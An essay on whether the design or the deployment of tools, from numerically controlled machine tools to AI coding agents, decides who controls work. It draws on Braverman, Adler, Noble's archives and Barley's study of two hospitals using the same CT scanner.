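# Does the design of AI tools decide who controls the work?

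## Deskilling, control, and the difference between design and deployment

Since the 1970s, historians, sociologists and economists have disputed how machines change workers' jobs. Some argue that designers build choices about who controls the work into a machine, while others argue that managers, workers and unions make those choices after it arrives. The dispute developed around factory equipment, especially machine tools, and now extends to software that uses artificial intelligence (AI). Control of the work covers who decides what workers do, how, in what order and at what pace, and who may overrule whom.

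An AI copilot makes suggestions while a person carries out a task, for instance by proposing the rest of a line of code as a programmer types it. An AI agent carries out a task of several steps itself, while a person directs, approves or checks its work. For instance, it might take a fault report, find the fault, rewrite the code and run the tests. Two companies could buy the same coding agent and give their programmers different jobs. At one, a programmer decides which feature the product needs, writes the request, reads the agent's plan and discards it if it is poor. At the other, product managers write the requests, the agent works overnight, and the programmer arrives to a queue of changes to approve or reject by evening.

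The maker of an agent decides some of the differences between these jobs. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without its user, separately from its capability. They keep the model, its software tools and the computer fixed and describe versions of one agent that differ in the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, as with a copilot. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time. A consultant can comment and pause the agent, but may have no way to take over or freely edit what it produces. A developer who removes the means of taking over therefore partly decides who may overrule whom.

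Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which at the second company is the product manager. By this definition, the programmer who clears the queue is not the agent's user. The company put the programmer in that position when it decided who may write requests and how many changes one person must check in a day. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, lists the scale of user roles alongside others that grade an agent by its task performance or by its own role towards the user. These scales all describe an agent and its user, but not the division of labour around them.

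### Braverman's argument

The modern form of the question dates from 1974, when Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* that management under capitalism tends to strip jobs of the knowledge and judgement they require, a process usually called deskilling. He worked largely from the writings of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". Braverman began with the problem that an employer who pays for a day of someone's time has not settled how much work will be done in it. As a gang boss at the Midvale Steel Works, Taylor reckoned that the machinists produced about a third of what they could, and he spent nearly three years trying to raise their output through dismissals, fines and cuts in piece rates. The machinists could hold out because they knew how fast the work could go and their employers did not.

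Taylor's remedy, as Braverman reconstructs it, has three steps. First, managers gather what the workers know. Taylor began a series of metal-cutting experiments in 1880 that ran for twenty-six years and produced between 30,000 and 50,000 recorded tests. They covered twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut, and Taylor reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best combination for each operation. Second, managers move planning from the shop to a separate department. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution and treats it as the key to the whole system, because managers cannot impose a method or a pace on workers who follow their own plan. Third, managers use the knowledge they alone now hold to prescribe each task, how to do it, and the exact time allowed.

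In Braverman's account, Taylor wanted to control labour at any given level of technology, and he did it through instructions and supervision, without needing new machines. Managers later used machinery to do mechanically what they had tried to do through organisation and discipline. Even a simple conveyor lets whoever sets its speed control how fast everyone along it works.

Braverman's main example was numerical control (NC), in which coded instructions, rather than a machinist's hands, control a machine tool. Under NC, he wrote, employers replace the machinist with three cheaper people. A parts programmer turns the engineering drawing into a planning sheet, a second worker punches the sheet onto tape, and an operator tends the machine while it follows the tape. The tape now holds the judgement that Taylor had tried to move onto an instruction card. One respondent to a University of Michigan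 survey of companies using NC said that training a conventional operator cost about twelve times as much as training an NC operator, which Braverman translated into four years of training against four months. Splitting the job also saves money because the employer pays the skilled rate only for the skilled part, a point Braverman takes from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. Since the same arrangement both cuts costs and increases control, an observer cannot tell from the arrangement alone which of them a manager was after.

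Braverman denied that the machine itself does the deskilling. In practical terms, he wrote, nothing prevents NC work from "remaining the province of the total craftsman", who already has the knowledge of metal-cutting that programming requires. The craftsman loses the work because the employer owns the machine and profits from dividing the job. Yet in the same passage Braverman adds that engineers already have the cheaper crew in mind as they work, and that this plan for labour "in part shapes the design itself". He therefore claims both that employers take a machine that would permit several arrangements and choose the one that divides the work, and that engineers build the division into the machine. He had little reason to separate these claims, since he thought both practices served the same interest and had the same result. But the claims lead to different remedies for anyone choosing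 between changing a product and changing a labour contract.

For evidence beyond the machine shop, Braverman relied on James Bright of the Harvard Business School, who had studied thirteen highly automated production systems in the 1950s. Bright ranked mechanisation on seventeen levels, from work with bare hands to machines that correct their own action. The skill required of workers rose over the first four levels, up to powered tools guided by hand, then declined overall, with a steep fall at the top. Bright's findings were useful evidence because he wrote from management's side and was not arguing for workers. But he studied operators in plants chosen for their advanced equipment, so his findings may not hold for a workforce as a whole.

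### Adler's reply

In *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, Paul Adler (1990) questions the step from local to general claims about deskilling, focusing on the reading of Marx that Braverman did much to establish. Adler suggests that Marx's deskilling thesis might be a polemical extension of some short-term trends into the long term. Firms under cost pressure do try to cut skills, which is often short-sighted and makes them less efficient later. But Adler argues that over decades, schooling spreads, new kinds of work appear, and workers who face constant technical change need broader knowledge to absorb it.

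Adler intends his figures only to make this plausible. Scoring every American occupation at its 1950 skill level, he estimates that the average job required the equivalent of 10.3 years of schooling in 1900 and 11.2 in 1970. Because each occupation's score stays fixed, the whole rise comes from people moving between occupations. Farm labourers and foremen fell from 17.7% of the employed to 1.3%, while professional and technical workers rose from 4.3% to 14.5%. The calculation would not register a loss of skill within an occupation, such as a machinist's job being reduced to loading parts.

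Adler therefore adds a review by the sociologist Kenneth Spenner, who found no study showing a long-run fall in skill within individual occupations, and a survey of the American workforce in 1967. The survey included 170 people who had kept the same job for five years and had seen their machines change. Of these, 53% said the job now needed more skill and 7% said less. Adler concedes that this result probably understates deskilling, because employers tend to replace the holders of deskilled jobs, and these workers, the ones Braverman was writing about, then drop out of the sample. A separate review of 197 case studies found support for both sides.

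This is a good reply to the claim that the workforce as a whole is losing skill, but it does little to answer the claim that a particular employer can use a particular machine to take the skill out of a particular job. Adler does not really dispute the second claim; he treats such cases as local exceptions to a larger trend. His explanation of that trend is also dated. He argued that engineers automate the simple functions first and leave workers the difficult ones, and in 1990 he could describe intellectual and creative functions as well beyond the most advanced technology. Feng and colleagues list resolving software issues unprompted among the things that agents already do, so for programmers at least, nobody can now assume that the difficult part stays with the person.

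Adler writes that if a job has lost skill, one should ask whether the equipment or the way it is used is responsible. If it is the equipment, one should ask whether technical necessity or employers' preferences shaped its design. Some influence from employers is easy to find, but Adler sets a higher standard of proof, which is to show that the wish to control workers outweighed performance and cost. He calls this "exceedingly difficult" and thinks that even David Noble's detailed history of machine tools fails to do it.

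### Four things that the debate mixes

Braverman and Adler are partly arguing about different things, because the debate over skill conflates four things that can change in different directions. The skill a job requires is the knowledge and judgement needed to do it competently, which Adler proposes to measure, in principle, by training time. A person's ability is what they can do, whether or not the job calls for it. Someone who spends years approving an agent's code may lose the ability to write it through disuse, even though the job may still require as much knowledge as before. Discretion over the task is the worker's freedom to decide what to do and how. The power to set the rules is the higher-level power to decide on targets, staffing, the choice of tool and who has the right to give orders. Control of the work consists of both discretion and rule-setting, and a highly skilled person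 can have very little of either.

Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, which has questioned national samples of workers since 1986, measures all four. On required skill, *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?*, by Davies, Felstead and colleagues, reports that the share of workers who would need a graduate-level qualification to get their current job rose from 20% in 1986 to 46% in 2024. Qualifications are a rough guide to ability, and about 35% of workers in 2024 held higher qualifications than their jobs required.

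*What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, measures discretion by combining four questions about how much say people have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them, and to what standard. By this index, 44% of employees had high discretion in 2012 and 34% in 2024. *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table*, an article from WISERD, the Welsh research institute that published the survey's findings, gives 62% for 1992. In 2024, 74% of employees said that management held meetings where they could air their views, but only 28% thought they had real influence over organisational decisions affecting their work.

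Required skill and discretion have thus diverged, though the gap may be smaller than the headline numbers suggest. The question about degrees concerns what a person would need to get the job, and employers can ask for more than the work requires. On a measure closer to the work, the share of jobs with more than six months of training was 32% in 1986 and 33% in 2024, with a peak of 41% in between. Required skill therefore held steady or rose while discretion fell by almost half. Adler can be broadly right about skill and Braverman about control in the same country. The survey cannot show whether technology contributed to either trend, because a national average combines thousands of tools and employers.

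### Three positions and what each predicts

If design embodies control, a tool should produce much the same roles wherever it is used. Noble is the best-known proponent of this view, and Braverman leans towards it in his remarks about engineers. The economist Stephen Marglin argued similarly that capitalists introduced the factory to secure themselves a place in production. Edwards and Ramirez (2016), in *When Should Workers Embrace or Resist New Technology?*, judge that argument far too extreme on the historical evidence, though they accept that factories strengthened employers. Robert Heilbroner, also an economist, made the same prediction without assuming a motive of control. He argued that large-scale production needs co-ordination, so managers appear. On either account, an agent built around a queue and an approval button would turn programmers into checkers at both a bank and a games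 studio.

The opposing view is that a tool does not determine who controls the work, so roles under the same tool should differ with management and bargaining. Adler attributes a form of this view to those critics of Braverman who saw no single trend in skill because employers have several options when they design jobs. Edwards and Ramirez cite Gallie's 1978 study as the classic attempt to undermine technological determinism, the doctrine that technology fixes social arrangements. They also cite Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who held in 1985 that politics, not any inherent property of technology, decides how new machines are designed. That claim is about choices made before the machine exists, so someone could accept it and still believe that a finished machine leaves its users no choice. The prediction that roles will vary between workplaces follows only if choices remain after purchase.

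Edwards and Ramirez hold that design sets limits and that bargaining decides what happens within them. Wanda Orlikowski, a scholar of organisations, takes the same view and calls it "soft" determinism, meaning that technology has effects but people and organisations moderate them. Edwards and Ramirez use the term "immanence" for how far an effect is built into the technology. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. If a machine gun takes three soldiers to operate, an army has little choice but to organise its gunners in threes. The gun's design determines much less firmly whether one of the three is in command, though that arrangement may seem natural. Similarly, an oil refinery has to run day and night, so its staff must work shifts, but the length and rotation of those shifts are open to choice. Edwards and Ramirez had studied factories where workers chose twelve-hour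 shifts themselves, and they suspect that the same hours imposed from above would have caused more discontent.

Office software is a case closer to AI. Early computer systems could count a typist's keystrokes per minute, and many observers in the 1980s assumed that employers would use the count. Often they did not, because first-line managers saw no point in the figures or preferred to judge people on broader grounds. Call-centre managers often do hold staff tightly to measures such as average call time. Managers in both settings could monitor staff, but they used that ability differently. Edwards and Ramirez draw the practical rule that the more firmly a technology fixes an effect, the closer the choice comes to "take it or leave it"; where the effect is less fixed, there is room to bargain over it.

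This middle view is the most believable of the three, but also the hardest to disprove, because its holders can explain identical roles by saying that the limits were tight and varied roles by saying that they were loose. They can make a testable prediction only if they name the limits beforehand, which is feasible for the coding agent. If the product doesn't let a reviewer edit a change, an agreement between an employer and a union can't add that ability unless the employer switches products or the vendor is willing to alter this one. But the number of changes that a reviewer must clear in a day should vary a great deal from company to company.

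### Design effects, deployment effects and the selection problem

Design covers what a tool's maker decides before the tool reaches a workplace: its features, its limits, its default settings and what it records. Deployment covers what an employer decides, alone or after bargaining, about the tool's use, including who gets it, its settings, staffing, targets and training.

A design effect is the change in workers' roles when the tool's design changes and the workplace stays the same. If the vendor of the coding agent removes the function for editing a proposed change, and programmers at a company that changes nothing else go from correcting code to accepting or rejecting it, that shift in their role is a design effect. A deployment effect is the change in workers' roles when the workplace's choices change and the tool stays the same. If the company keeps the same version of the agent but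 lets programmers write the requests instead of product managers, any say the programmers gain is a deployment effect.

If design embodies control, design should have a large effect and deployment a small one, and the reverse should hold if outcomes are open. If design sets limits, the size of the deployment effect should depend on the design. An employer and a union have plenty to disagree about when an agent has many settings, but almost nothing when it has none. In that case, there would be no fixed share of the outcome that the tool determines, and an average across many products would describe none of them well.

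Most evidence on machines and jobs shows neither effect cleanly, because employers buy tools that suit the control they already want. Because of this selection problem, a link between tool and role need not mean that the tool caused the role. A company that has already decided to run its programmers from a queue will choose an agent with a good queue, and a survey would then find the agent and the narrow job together even if the purchase had changed nothing. The same doubt applies to Braverman's machine shops, since owners who bought numerically controlled machines to do without machinists might have divided the work on their old machines too, as Taylor did.

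Selection also affects vendors, because they have to sell to those same employers. If enough customers want queues, vendors will build them, and a later customer who never asked for a queue will get one with the product. The effect on that customer's programmers would be an effect of design, even though the design originated in what other employers wanted. Braverman described engineers who had absorbed management's preferences so thoroughly that they mistook them for scientific necessity. Archival research would be needed to establish whether the makers of machine tools worked that way.

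## What the archives show about why machines were designed as they were

In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, the historian David Noble (2011) examines why machine tools were automated as they were. He draws on project records at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an inventor's diary and business files, patents, and interviews with many of the engineers. He argues that the Americans who automated machine tools after the Second World War had two workable methods. They dropped the one that relied on machinists, and Noble thinks a wish to control machinists was part of the reason.

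### Record-playback and numerical control

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal from a block until the part has the right shape, size and finish. On a conventional machine, the machinist reads the drawing, decides the order of the cuts, and sets the cutting speed and the feed, which is how fast the tool advances through the metal. A factory that made millions of one part could build a special machine for it, but many parts were made in small batches. An automatic machine tool for those parts had to switch easily between jobs, which it could do if its instructions were on a tape. Wartime work on aiming guns had already produced motors that followed electrical signals precisely, so the new problem was how to get the instructions onto the tape.

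Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated a system called record-playback in 1947. While someone made the first part in the ordinary way, small generators attached to the machine produced electrical signals whose timing shifted with the machine's position, and a magnetic tape recorded the shifts. When the tape was played back, the control drove the motors so that the machine's signals matched the recorded ones, and the machine repeated the original movements to within a thousandth of an inch.

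The recording included the small corrections that a machinist makes without thinking, for instance as a cutter wears. The engineers worked out ways to erase mistakes, remove pauses and replay a slow recording at a higher speed, though they never finished all of them. Each new part required a skilled machinist to make a new recording, but the engineers expected unskilled workers to load and unload the machine during playback. Holmes's superior, Harry Palmer, called the system a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". Record-playback would have kept some machinists essential to production while reducing the need for others. Companies that record office workers to train AI agents now work on a similar principle.

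Numerical control, Braverman's main example, uses no recording. The programmer, usually in an office, calculates the path of the cutter's centre, which runs parallel to the finished surface at a distance equal to the cutter's radius. The programmer then divides this path into short straight lines. For each line, the punched tape carries the programmer's figures for how far the machine must move along each axis and how long the move should take.

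In the version MIT built, the control unit turned each distance into electrical pulses, each of which represented 0.0005 inch of movement. To cut a line one inch along and half an inch across, it sent 2,000 pulses to one motor and 1,000 to the other in the same time, so that both movements finished together. It cut curves as a series of such lines. Sensors measured the machine's actual position so that the control unit could correct errors. In principle, this left the machinist only the machine-tending that Braverman described, while the programmer had to plan every movement before cutting began.

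### The Air Force and MIT

Numerical control began with John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. On 15 June 1949 the Air Force gave him a $200,000 contract and twenty-one months to build a machine that would cut wing surfaces automatically from instructions on cards or tape. Parsons had a fairly modest machine in mind. It would move the cutter to a calculated position, make a straight cut, then move over and cut again, and a worker would file off the ridges. He hired MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory as a subcontractor to supply the controls.

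The laboratory's engineers wanted a machine that could move along three axes at once and carve any shape that mathematics could describe, which required far more computing. One reason was that they needed new uses for Whirlwind, a digital computer the laboratory was building, whose cost had alarmed its Navy sponsors. A few weeks into the project, Gordon Brown, the laboratory's director, wrote to an MIT colleague that it offered a "wonderful opportunity" to continue two researchers' thesis work. In December 1949 Jay Forrester, who ran Whirlwind, wrote that the project's staff should work out its objectives themselves instead of taking them from the sponsors. Parsons protested that he had contracted to deliver a machine for cutting wings. By 1951 he had lost the project and MIT had its own Air Force contract. The laboratory demonstrated its machine in September 1952.

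These letters and memoranda are the strongest part of Noble's case, because the people making the decisions wrote them at the time. They show engineers designing a machine to suit their research and funding, with little interest in what an ordinary machine shop could afford. The passages Noble quotes from them do not mention taking control away from machinists.

Few companies would spend their own money on numerical control. In 1955 the Air Force rewrote the specifications for machine tools it planned to stockpile, requiring numerical control instead of templates. It ordered 63 new machines and the conversion of 42 existing ones, and paid contractors to learn to use them. Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the control systems, estimated that this brought public spending on the technology to over $62 million. The Air Force also insisted on a common programming language, APT (Automatically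 Programmed Tools), which could direct a cutter along five axes but needed a large computer and highly trained programmers. Small machine shops, unlike aircraft companies, could not pass that expense on to the government.

Britain had no buyer comparable to the US Air Force. *Continuous Path* (Hamilton, 1997) describes four British projects of the mid-1950s to build automatic controls for machine tools. The firms abandoned all four when the market they expected failed to appear. Hamilton attributes this mainly to the conservatism of the machine tool makers, along with poor marketing by the electronics firms. But American machine tool makers had also been reluctant until the Air Force placed its orders, so the comparison supports Noble's view that Air Force money was important. Even with that money, the technology spread slowly. *Firms Begin Replacing Skilled Laborers with Automated Tools*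 (Hanna, 2023) cites a trade journal's figure that numerically controlled machines made up less than 1% of machine tools in use in 1973.

### What managers wanted

Managers' role is harder to document. In January 1946 a strike closed every GE plant in the country, and machinists were prominent among the union's leaders. Noble treats the strike and later disputes as the background to GE's interest in automation. That is plausible, but the same disputes also led to record-playback, so they cannot by themselves explain why GE gave it up.

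Noble's account of why the machines were designed as they were relies largely on interviews. GE's engineers remembered a visitor from a machine tool company who wanted a machine that would "Do what I say, not what I do". Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, said that record-playback left speeds, feeds and output with the machinist, whereas numerical control gave them to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" But Holmes, one of the GE engineers, was looking back over some thirty years, and by then everyone involved knew which method had won. He and his colleagues also remembered technical and commercial obstacles. The record-playback system had about two hundred electronic tubes and several unfinished features, it reproduced any error in the template used to guide a cut, and GE had already spent a good deal on it. GE also marketed it only to machine tool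 makers, who disliked inventions that made their existing designs obsolete.

Hanna also cites a shortage of skilled machinists, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had warned about as early as 1947. Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, replies that companies could have trained more machinists. This is a fair point about the long run, but training would not have helped a company that had to deliver aircraft parts that year.

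Some evidence from the time does suggest that control was a motive. One designer of numerical systems objected that programming by hand at the machine "does not contribute toward close production control by management". MOOG, which had once sold a milling machine programmed by its operator, advertised its later numerical controls by promising that "operators are no longer faced with making critical production decisions". These makers evidently thought that managers would pay for control, or at least that the idea would appeal to them.

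Inside the Air Force, the argument was about cost. Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, argued in 1951 that recording a machine's motion would be a much cheaper way to control it than computing every step. He lost the argument, and Captain Joseph Columbro, to whom he reported, later recalled that senior officers felt they had already spent too much on numerical control to try something different. The Air Force's own files might have settled the matter, but they had been destroyed before Noble began his research.

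The clearest sign that managers would give up savings for control comes from Ford. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in Ford's Dearborn tool and die shop, spent a few hours teaching two machinists to program straight cuts with a calculator and a tape punch. On three typical parts, their method cost a fifth as much as programming by the company's computer specialists and took a quarter of the time. The shop used it for about a year and a half. As contract talks approached, the United Auto Workers insisted that programming stay with its members, and Ford ordered Kuhn back to the computer method.

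Noble relies heavily here on Kuhn, who had a grievance. Still, the managers had seen the cheaper method work in their own shop. This episode comes closer than anything in the history of GE or MIT to meeting Adler's standard of proof, which requires showing that control outweighed performance and cost. But it shows a choice about how to deploy the machines, not how to design them. Ford's machines ran on numerical control before, during and after the experiment, and the company changed only who wrote the tapes and how.

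### Noble's own distinction

Noble's 1979 essay has separate parts on choices in design, choices in deployment, and what happened on the shop floor. To illustrate deployment, Noble describes asking two managers at a Connecticut plant why their operators did not write simple programs themselves. They answered that operators would not know how to set speeds and feeds. Noble pointed out that the same people probably did so already on conventional machines. The managers then said that operators could not understand the programming language, and he replied that operators often read the punched tape to see what was coming. Eventually one of the managers admitted that they did not want operators to write programs.

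Production did not go as the managers had planned either. Castings varied, cutters wore down and programs contained mistakes, so someone who understood metal-cutting had to stand by and intervene. The machines had a dial that let the operator do this by overriding the programmed feed. In some shops Noble found the dials set uniformly at 70% or 80%, because operators used them to hold down the pace, as machinists had done in Taylor's day. Some managers responded by writing programs that ran at 130%. Others locked the dials, and then had trouble turning out good parts. Many employers who had put unskilled people on the new machines soon reversed the decision.

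Noble holds that designers built managers' aims into the machine, but that whether managers achieved those aims depended on their strength relative to workers in each shop. He therefore fits the view that design embodies control less closely than his reputation suggests.

### Complex parts, robots and small shops

Numerical control may simply have suited the Air Force, which paid for it, better than record-playback did. Noble concedes that the Air Force wanted parts that required four or five axes of movement at once, often in difficult materials, and that record-playback could not produce them, because no machinist could make the movements to be recorded. In his later book, he answers that machinists could do more than 90% of metalworking. If so, the Air Force's needs explain why it paid for numerical control, but not why hardly anyone sold record-playback to the rest of industry. To explain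 that, Noble has to rely on the attraction of Air Force money and GE's sales policy at least as much as on managers' wish for control.

The success of record-playback in robotics, which Noble himself describes, is awkward for his argument. George Devol and Joseph Engelberger developed an industrial robot that a worker taught by guiding its arm through a task, and General Motors became the first buyer in 1961. The company had publicly fought the auto workers' union over managers' authority, yet it bought a machine that people on the shop floor could program by hand. Noble explains that recording suited robots because their movements were very hard to describe mathematically. Managers sometimes complained that workers would use the programming to slow the job down, but they accepted it where the alternative was impractical. This suggests that technical fit also mattered more in the choice of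 machine tools than Noble allows.

B. Kuttner, the president of a Michigan company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, raised a different objection in a letter to The New York Review of Books. The magazine printed it in December 1984 with a reply from James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book. Kuttner argued that the typical user of numerical control was a job shop, a small firm that makes batches of perhaps 50 to 2,000 parts to order, rather than an aircraft company. Ninety per cent of job shops had fewer than fifty employees, and a trade association estimated that they had about 90% of the numerically controlled machines in production. Kuttner had never seen a shop adopt the technology successfully without an experienced machinist in charge, who both planned how to cut the metal and oversaw the cutting. He called this the opposite of deskilling.

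Fallows doubted the numbers. In a 1983 inventory by the journal *American Machinist*, plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment. Some of the gap may come from definitions, because a large plant can contain several job shops, but Kuttner had said he meant small firms. Fallows agreed that the smallest establishments were increasing their share as prices fell. He also shared part of Kuttner's complaint, since he admired Noble's history but was much less persuaded by the suggestion that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

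Kuttner's point about machinists holds even after his figures are corrected. If machinists planned the work in small shops and programmers planned it in aircraft plants, then numerical control alone did not determine who did the planning. Surveys would be needed to show how often machinists did it, since Kuttner was a businessman reporting what he had seen. The small shops of 1984 also may not have been using the kind of machine that the Air Force had ordered in 1955. By 1984 many machines had their own small computers, an arrangement called computer numerical control (CNC), and a machinist could write or correct a program at the machine. Some of the difference between Kuttner's machinists and Noble's may therefore come from a change in design.

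### Attempts to build the opposite design

In the 1980s, researchers in Britain and Scandinavia tried to build machines around workers' skills from the start. Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology, led the British work, which was funded by two public research councils. He wanted a system of computer-controlled machines whose operators would not be subordinate to them. Engineers and social scientists worked on the design together, using a CNC lathe as their main test case. The machinist was to program the lathe at the machine, try a cut, alter it and make the final decision on speeds and feeds, while the computer did the calculations and offered advice. Unlike record-playback, the design gave the machinist the mathematical power of numerical control.

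A larger project followed in 1986, with European Community funding and partners in Britain, Denmark and West Germany. The researchers built demonstration systems, but these did not become a widely sold product. Meanwhile, commercial manufacturers were selling controls that allowed programming at the machine. An employer could buy these controls and get much of what Rosenbrock wanted without sharing his purpose. However easy a designer made it for machinists to program, the employer could still give the programming to someone else.

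From 1981 to 1985, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union ran the UTOPIA project with researchers in Sweden and Denmark. It dealt with newspaper production, where computers threatened the typographers' craft. Scandinavian unions had worked with researchers before. In 1971, according to Noble's 1979 essay, Norwegian metalworkers engaged the government-run Norwegian Computing Center to study new production systems for them. Such projects helped unions bargain over systems that vendors had already designed. UTOPIA's founders thought this left too little to bargain over, so they decided to help design a system themselves.

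In the UTOPIA project, typographers and researchers tried out page layout and image work on paper and plywood mock-ups, then specified the tools they wanted. Liber, a Swedish company developing a newspaper system called TIPS, drew on their work, and the Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tried out the image-processing part. Liber then ran into financial trouble, and the complete system never became established on the market. From 1985, cheap desktop publishing also let journalists and designers lay out pages themselves, which a better workstation for typographers could not prevent. UTOPIA's method of designing with mock-ups and future users spread much further than its product.

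Both projects show that engineers could design advanced equipment around a skilled worker. They are weaker evidence that employers would have refused to buy such equipment, because few ever had the chance.

### From intentions to roles

Archives can show historians what designers and their sponsors wanted and which alternatives they rejected. Historians cannot establish the effect on machinists' jobs in the same way, because they would need to know how machinists would have fared with record-playback, which hardly any machine shop used. Noble cites a 1968 British study that found six record-playback machines in use. The machinists who ran them had kept their old pay scale and their control over the process, as he would predict. But six machines are very few, and their owners may have bought them because they already meant to leave the work to machinists.

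## The same machine in different workplaces

Other researchers compare jobs at two or more workplaces that already use the same machine. If the jobs differ, the machine alone cannot explain the difference, because every workplace has it. The explanation must involve each workplace's staffing, management, training, bargaining or history. One employer may have wanted more control than another, but since both had the same machine, that wish affected the jobs through how the employer deployed it.

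When jobs around the same machine differ between workplaces, the machine can be used with more than one way of organizing the work. Similar jobs would not prove that the machine determined them, because managers in different companies may have learned the same way of dividing work. Taylor offered them a method that they could apply with any equipment.

### Two hospitals with the same scanner

Stephen Barley, an American organisational researcher, published the best-known comparison of this kind in 1986. Johnson, Langley and colleagues (2007) reprinted it in a book on strategy as *Technology as an occasion for structuring*. Barley studied the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, as each began using an identical computed tomography (CT) scanner. A CT scanner combines X-ray readings from many angles into images of slices through the body.

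*A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells the study and explains why the scanner unsettled both departments. With ordinary X-rays, a technologist ran the machine and a radiologist, who is a doctor, interpreted the images. Standard procedures kept the two jobs apart. An X-ray of an arm, for instance, required four images in set positions, which a technologist could take without knowing how to read them. With CT, the staff adjusted the scan in response to the images as they appeared, so whoever ran the scanner needed some ability to interpret them.

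Barley followed the staff before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months after they came into use. He sorted the exchanges between radiologists and technologists into recurring types, which he called scripts. In "direction giving", a radiologist tells a technologist what to do, usually without a reason. In "preference stating", the radiologist says which procedure would be best and often explains why. Both could lead to the same scan, but preference stating also teaches the technologist how to choose next time. Barley also plotted how the radiologists' share of decisions about running the scanner changed over the months.

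Suburban opened its unit with one radiologist who knew CT and four technologists, two of whom had used a body scanner before. The technologists explained their choices without being asked, the radiologist confirmed them, and by the end of the third week they were solving problems together. Then five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the unit. They asked the technologists what the images showed, which reversed the usual order of authority, and the technologists tried to teach them without appearing to. "It's not my job to tell them how to do their job," one technologist said nervously. Some radiologists blamed technologists for faults in the equipment. The radiologists withdrew to their office to avoid these encounters, and the technologists took over routine scanning decisions.

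Urban started with two radiologists who knew CT and eight technologists who did not. The radiologists gave orders, contradicted them, and often took the controls themselves. The technologists saw no method in the orders and kept asking for more, which convinced the radiologists that the technologists were not trying to learn. After four weeks the radiologists decided to stay out of the scanning area to make the technologists more independent. Instead, the technologists came to the office with questions and got derisive answers, and at the end of the sixth week the radiologists went back to the scanning area. The pattern changed only on day 105, when the department moved out the four technologists whom the radiologists thought least competent and brought in radiologists new to CT. From then on, radiologists and technologists asked each other for direction.

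By the end, Suburban's technologists ran the scanner with considerable autonomy, while Urban's radiologists stayed in the room and kept more of their traditional authority. Both hospitals had made a similar staffing change, bringing in radiologists who did not know CT, but this drove radiologists and technologists apart at Suburban and brought them together at Urban. The scanner cannot explain that difference, though it may well explain why both hospitals lost the settled division of labour they had under X-ray when CT arrived.

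### Hunter's re-analysis

Barley claimed that the two departments decentralised at different rates and in different numbers of phases. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed Barley's data and disputed both claims. The dispute is about how to fit a curve to the radiologists' share of decisions, and Hunter changed Barley's method in three ways.

The first was to transform the share before analysing it. A share cannot go above 100%. With *n* independent decisions, the variance of an observed share *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The arcsine transformation, usually the arcsine of the square root of *p*, makes the variance more even by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. On the new scale, a fall from 95% to 85% is about 1.7 times as large as a fall from 60% to 50%. This could matter for Urban, where radiologists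 began by making a high percentage of the decisions, because a decline that looks slow in percentage points would look faster after the transformation.

Hunter also replaced Barley's straight lines with power curves, which allow change to be rapid at first and slower later. Finally, he used fewer dummy variables in the models that combined the two hospitals. A dummy variable is 0 before a given date and 1 after it, which lets the fitted line shift at that date. An analyst who adds more of them can therefore find more phases. With these changes, Hunter no longer found that the departments decentralised at different rates or through a different number of phases.

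The new curves weaken the claim that one machine produced two distinct courses of development, a claim many later writers have used the study to support. These results concern the path of change, and two departments that decentralise at the same rate from different starting points can still end with different people in control. The curves also don't alter Barley's record of what people said to each other or who stayed in the scanning room. Hunter recommends that researchers state in advance what would count as a different outcome, which is sensible because any two workplaces will differ in something.

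### A simulation of the two departments

Barley attributed the divergence to how expertise was distributed in each department and to "specific historical processes", as quoted in an earlier working paper by Hunter. Black and colleagues tried to make the first part of that explanation exact with a simulation. It tracks the fraction of the scanner's operating procedures that radiologists and technologists each know. Technologists carry out any procedure they know, and radiologists carry out those that only radiologists know. When neither group knows a procedure, the group that knows more overall is more likely to try it, and so to learn it.

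In the simulation, radiologists at both hospitals start out knowing 50% of the procedures. The only difference is that technologists start out knowing 30% at Suburban and 10% at Urban. On the first day at Suburban, the technologists handle the 30% they know, the radiologist handles the 35% that only the radiologist knows, and the remaining 35% are new to everyone. At Urban the figures are 10%, 45% and 45%. Urban's radiologists know five times as much as its technologists, so they take most of the new procedures as well. The technologists get little practice and stay dependent on the radiologists. Suburban's technologists get enough practice to catch up and eventually do most of the scanning.

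This version does not explain why Suburban's radiologists left the room. Black and colleagues therefore added a second kind of knowledge, the ability to read CT images, and a rule that radiologists stay away when technologists can read something in the images that the radiologists cannot. Suburban's technologists had learned some of this from the first radiologist, who talked them through the images. Urban's technologists had learned very little, so the newcomers there had no reason to feel embarrassed. In the model, radiologists who know more can take over the controls, but their higher rank also lets them leave when technologists know more, which prevents the technologists from taking over diagnosis.

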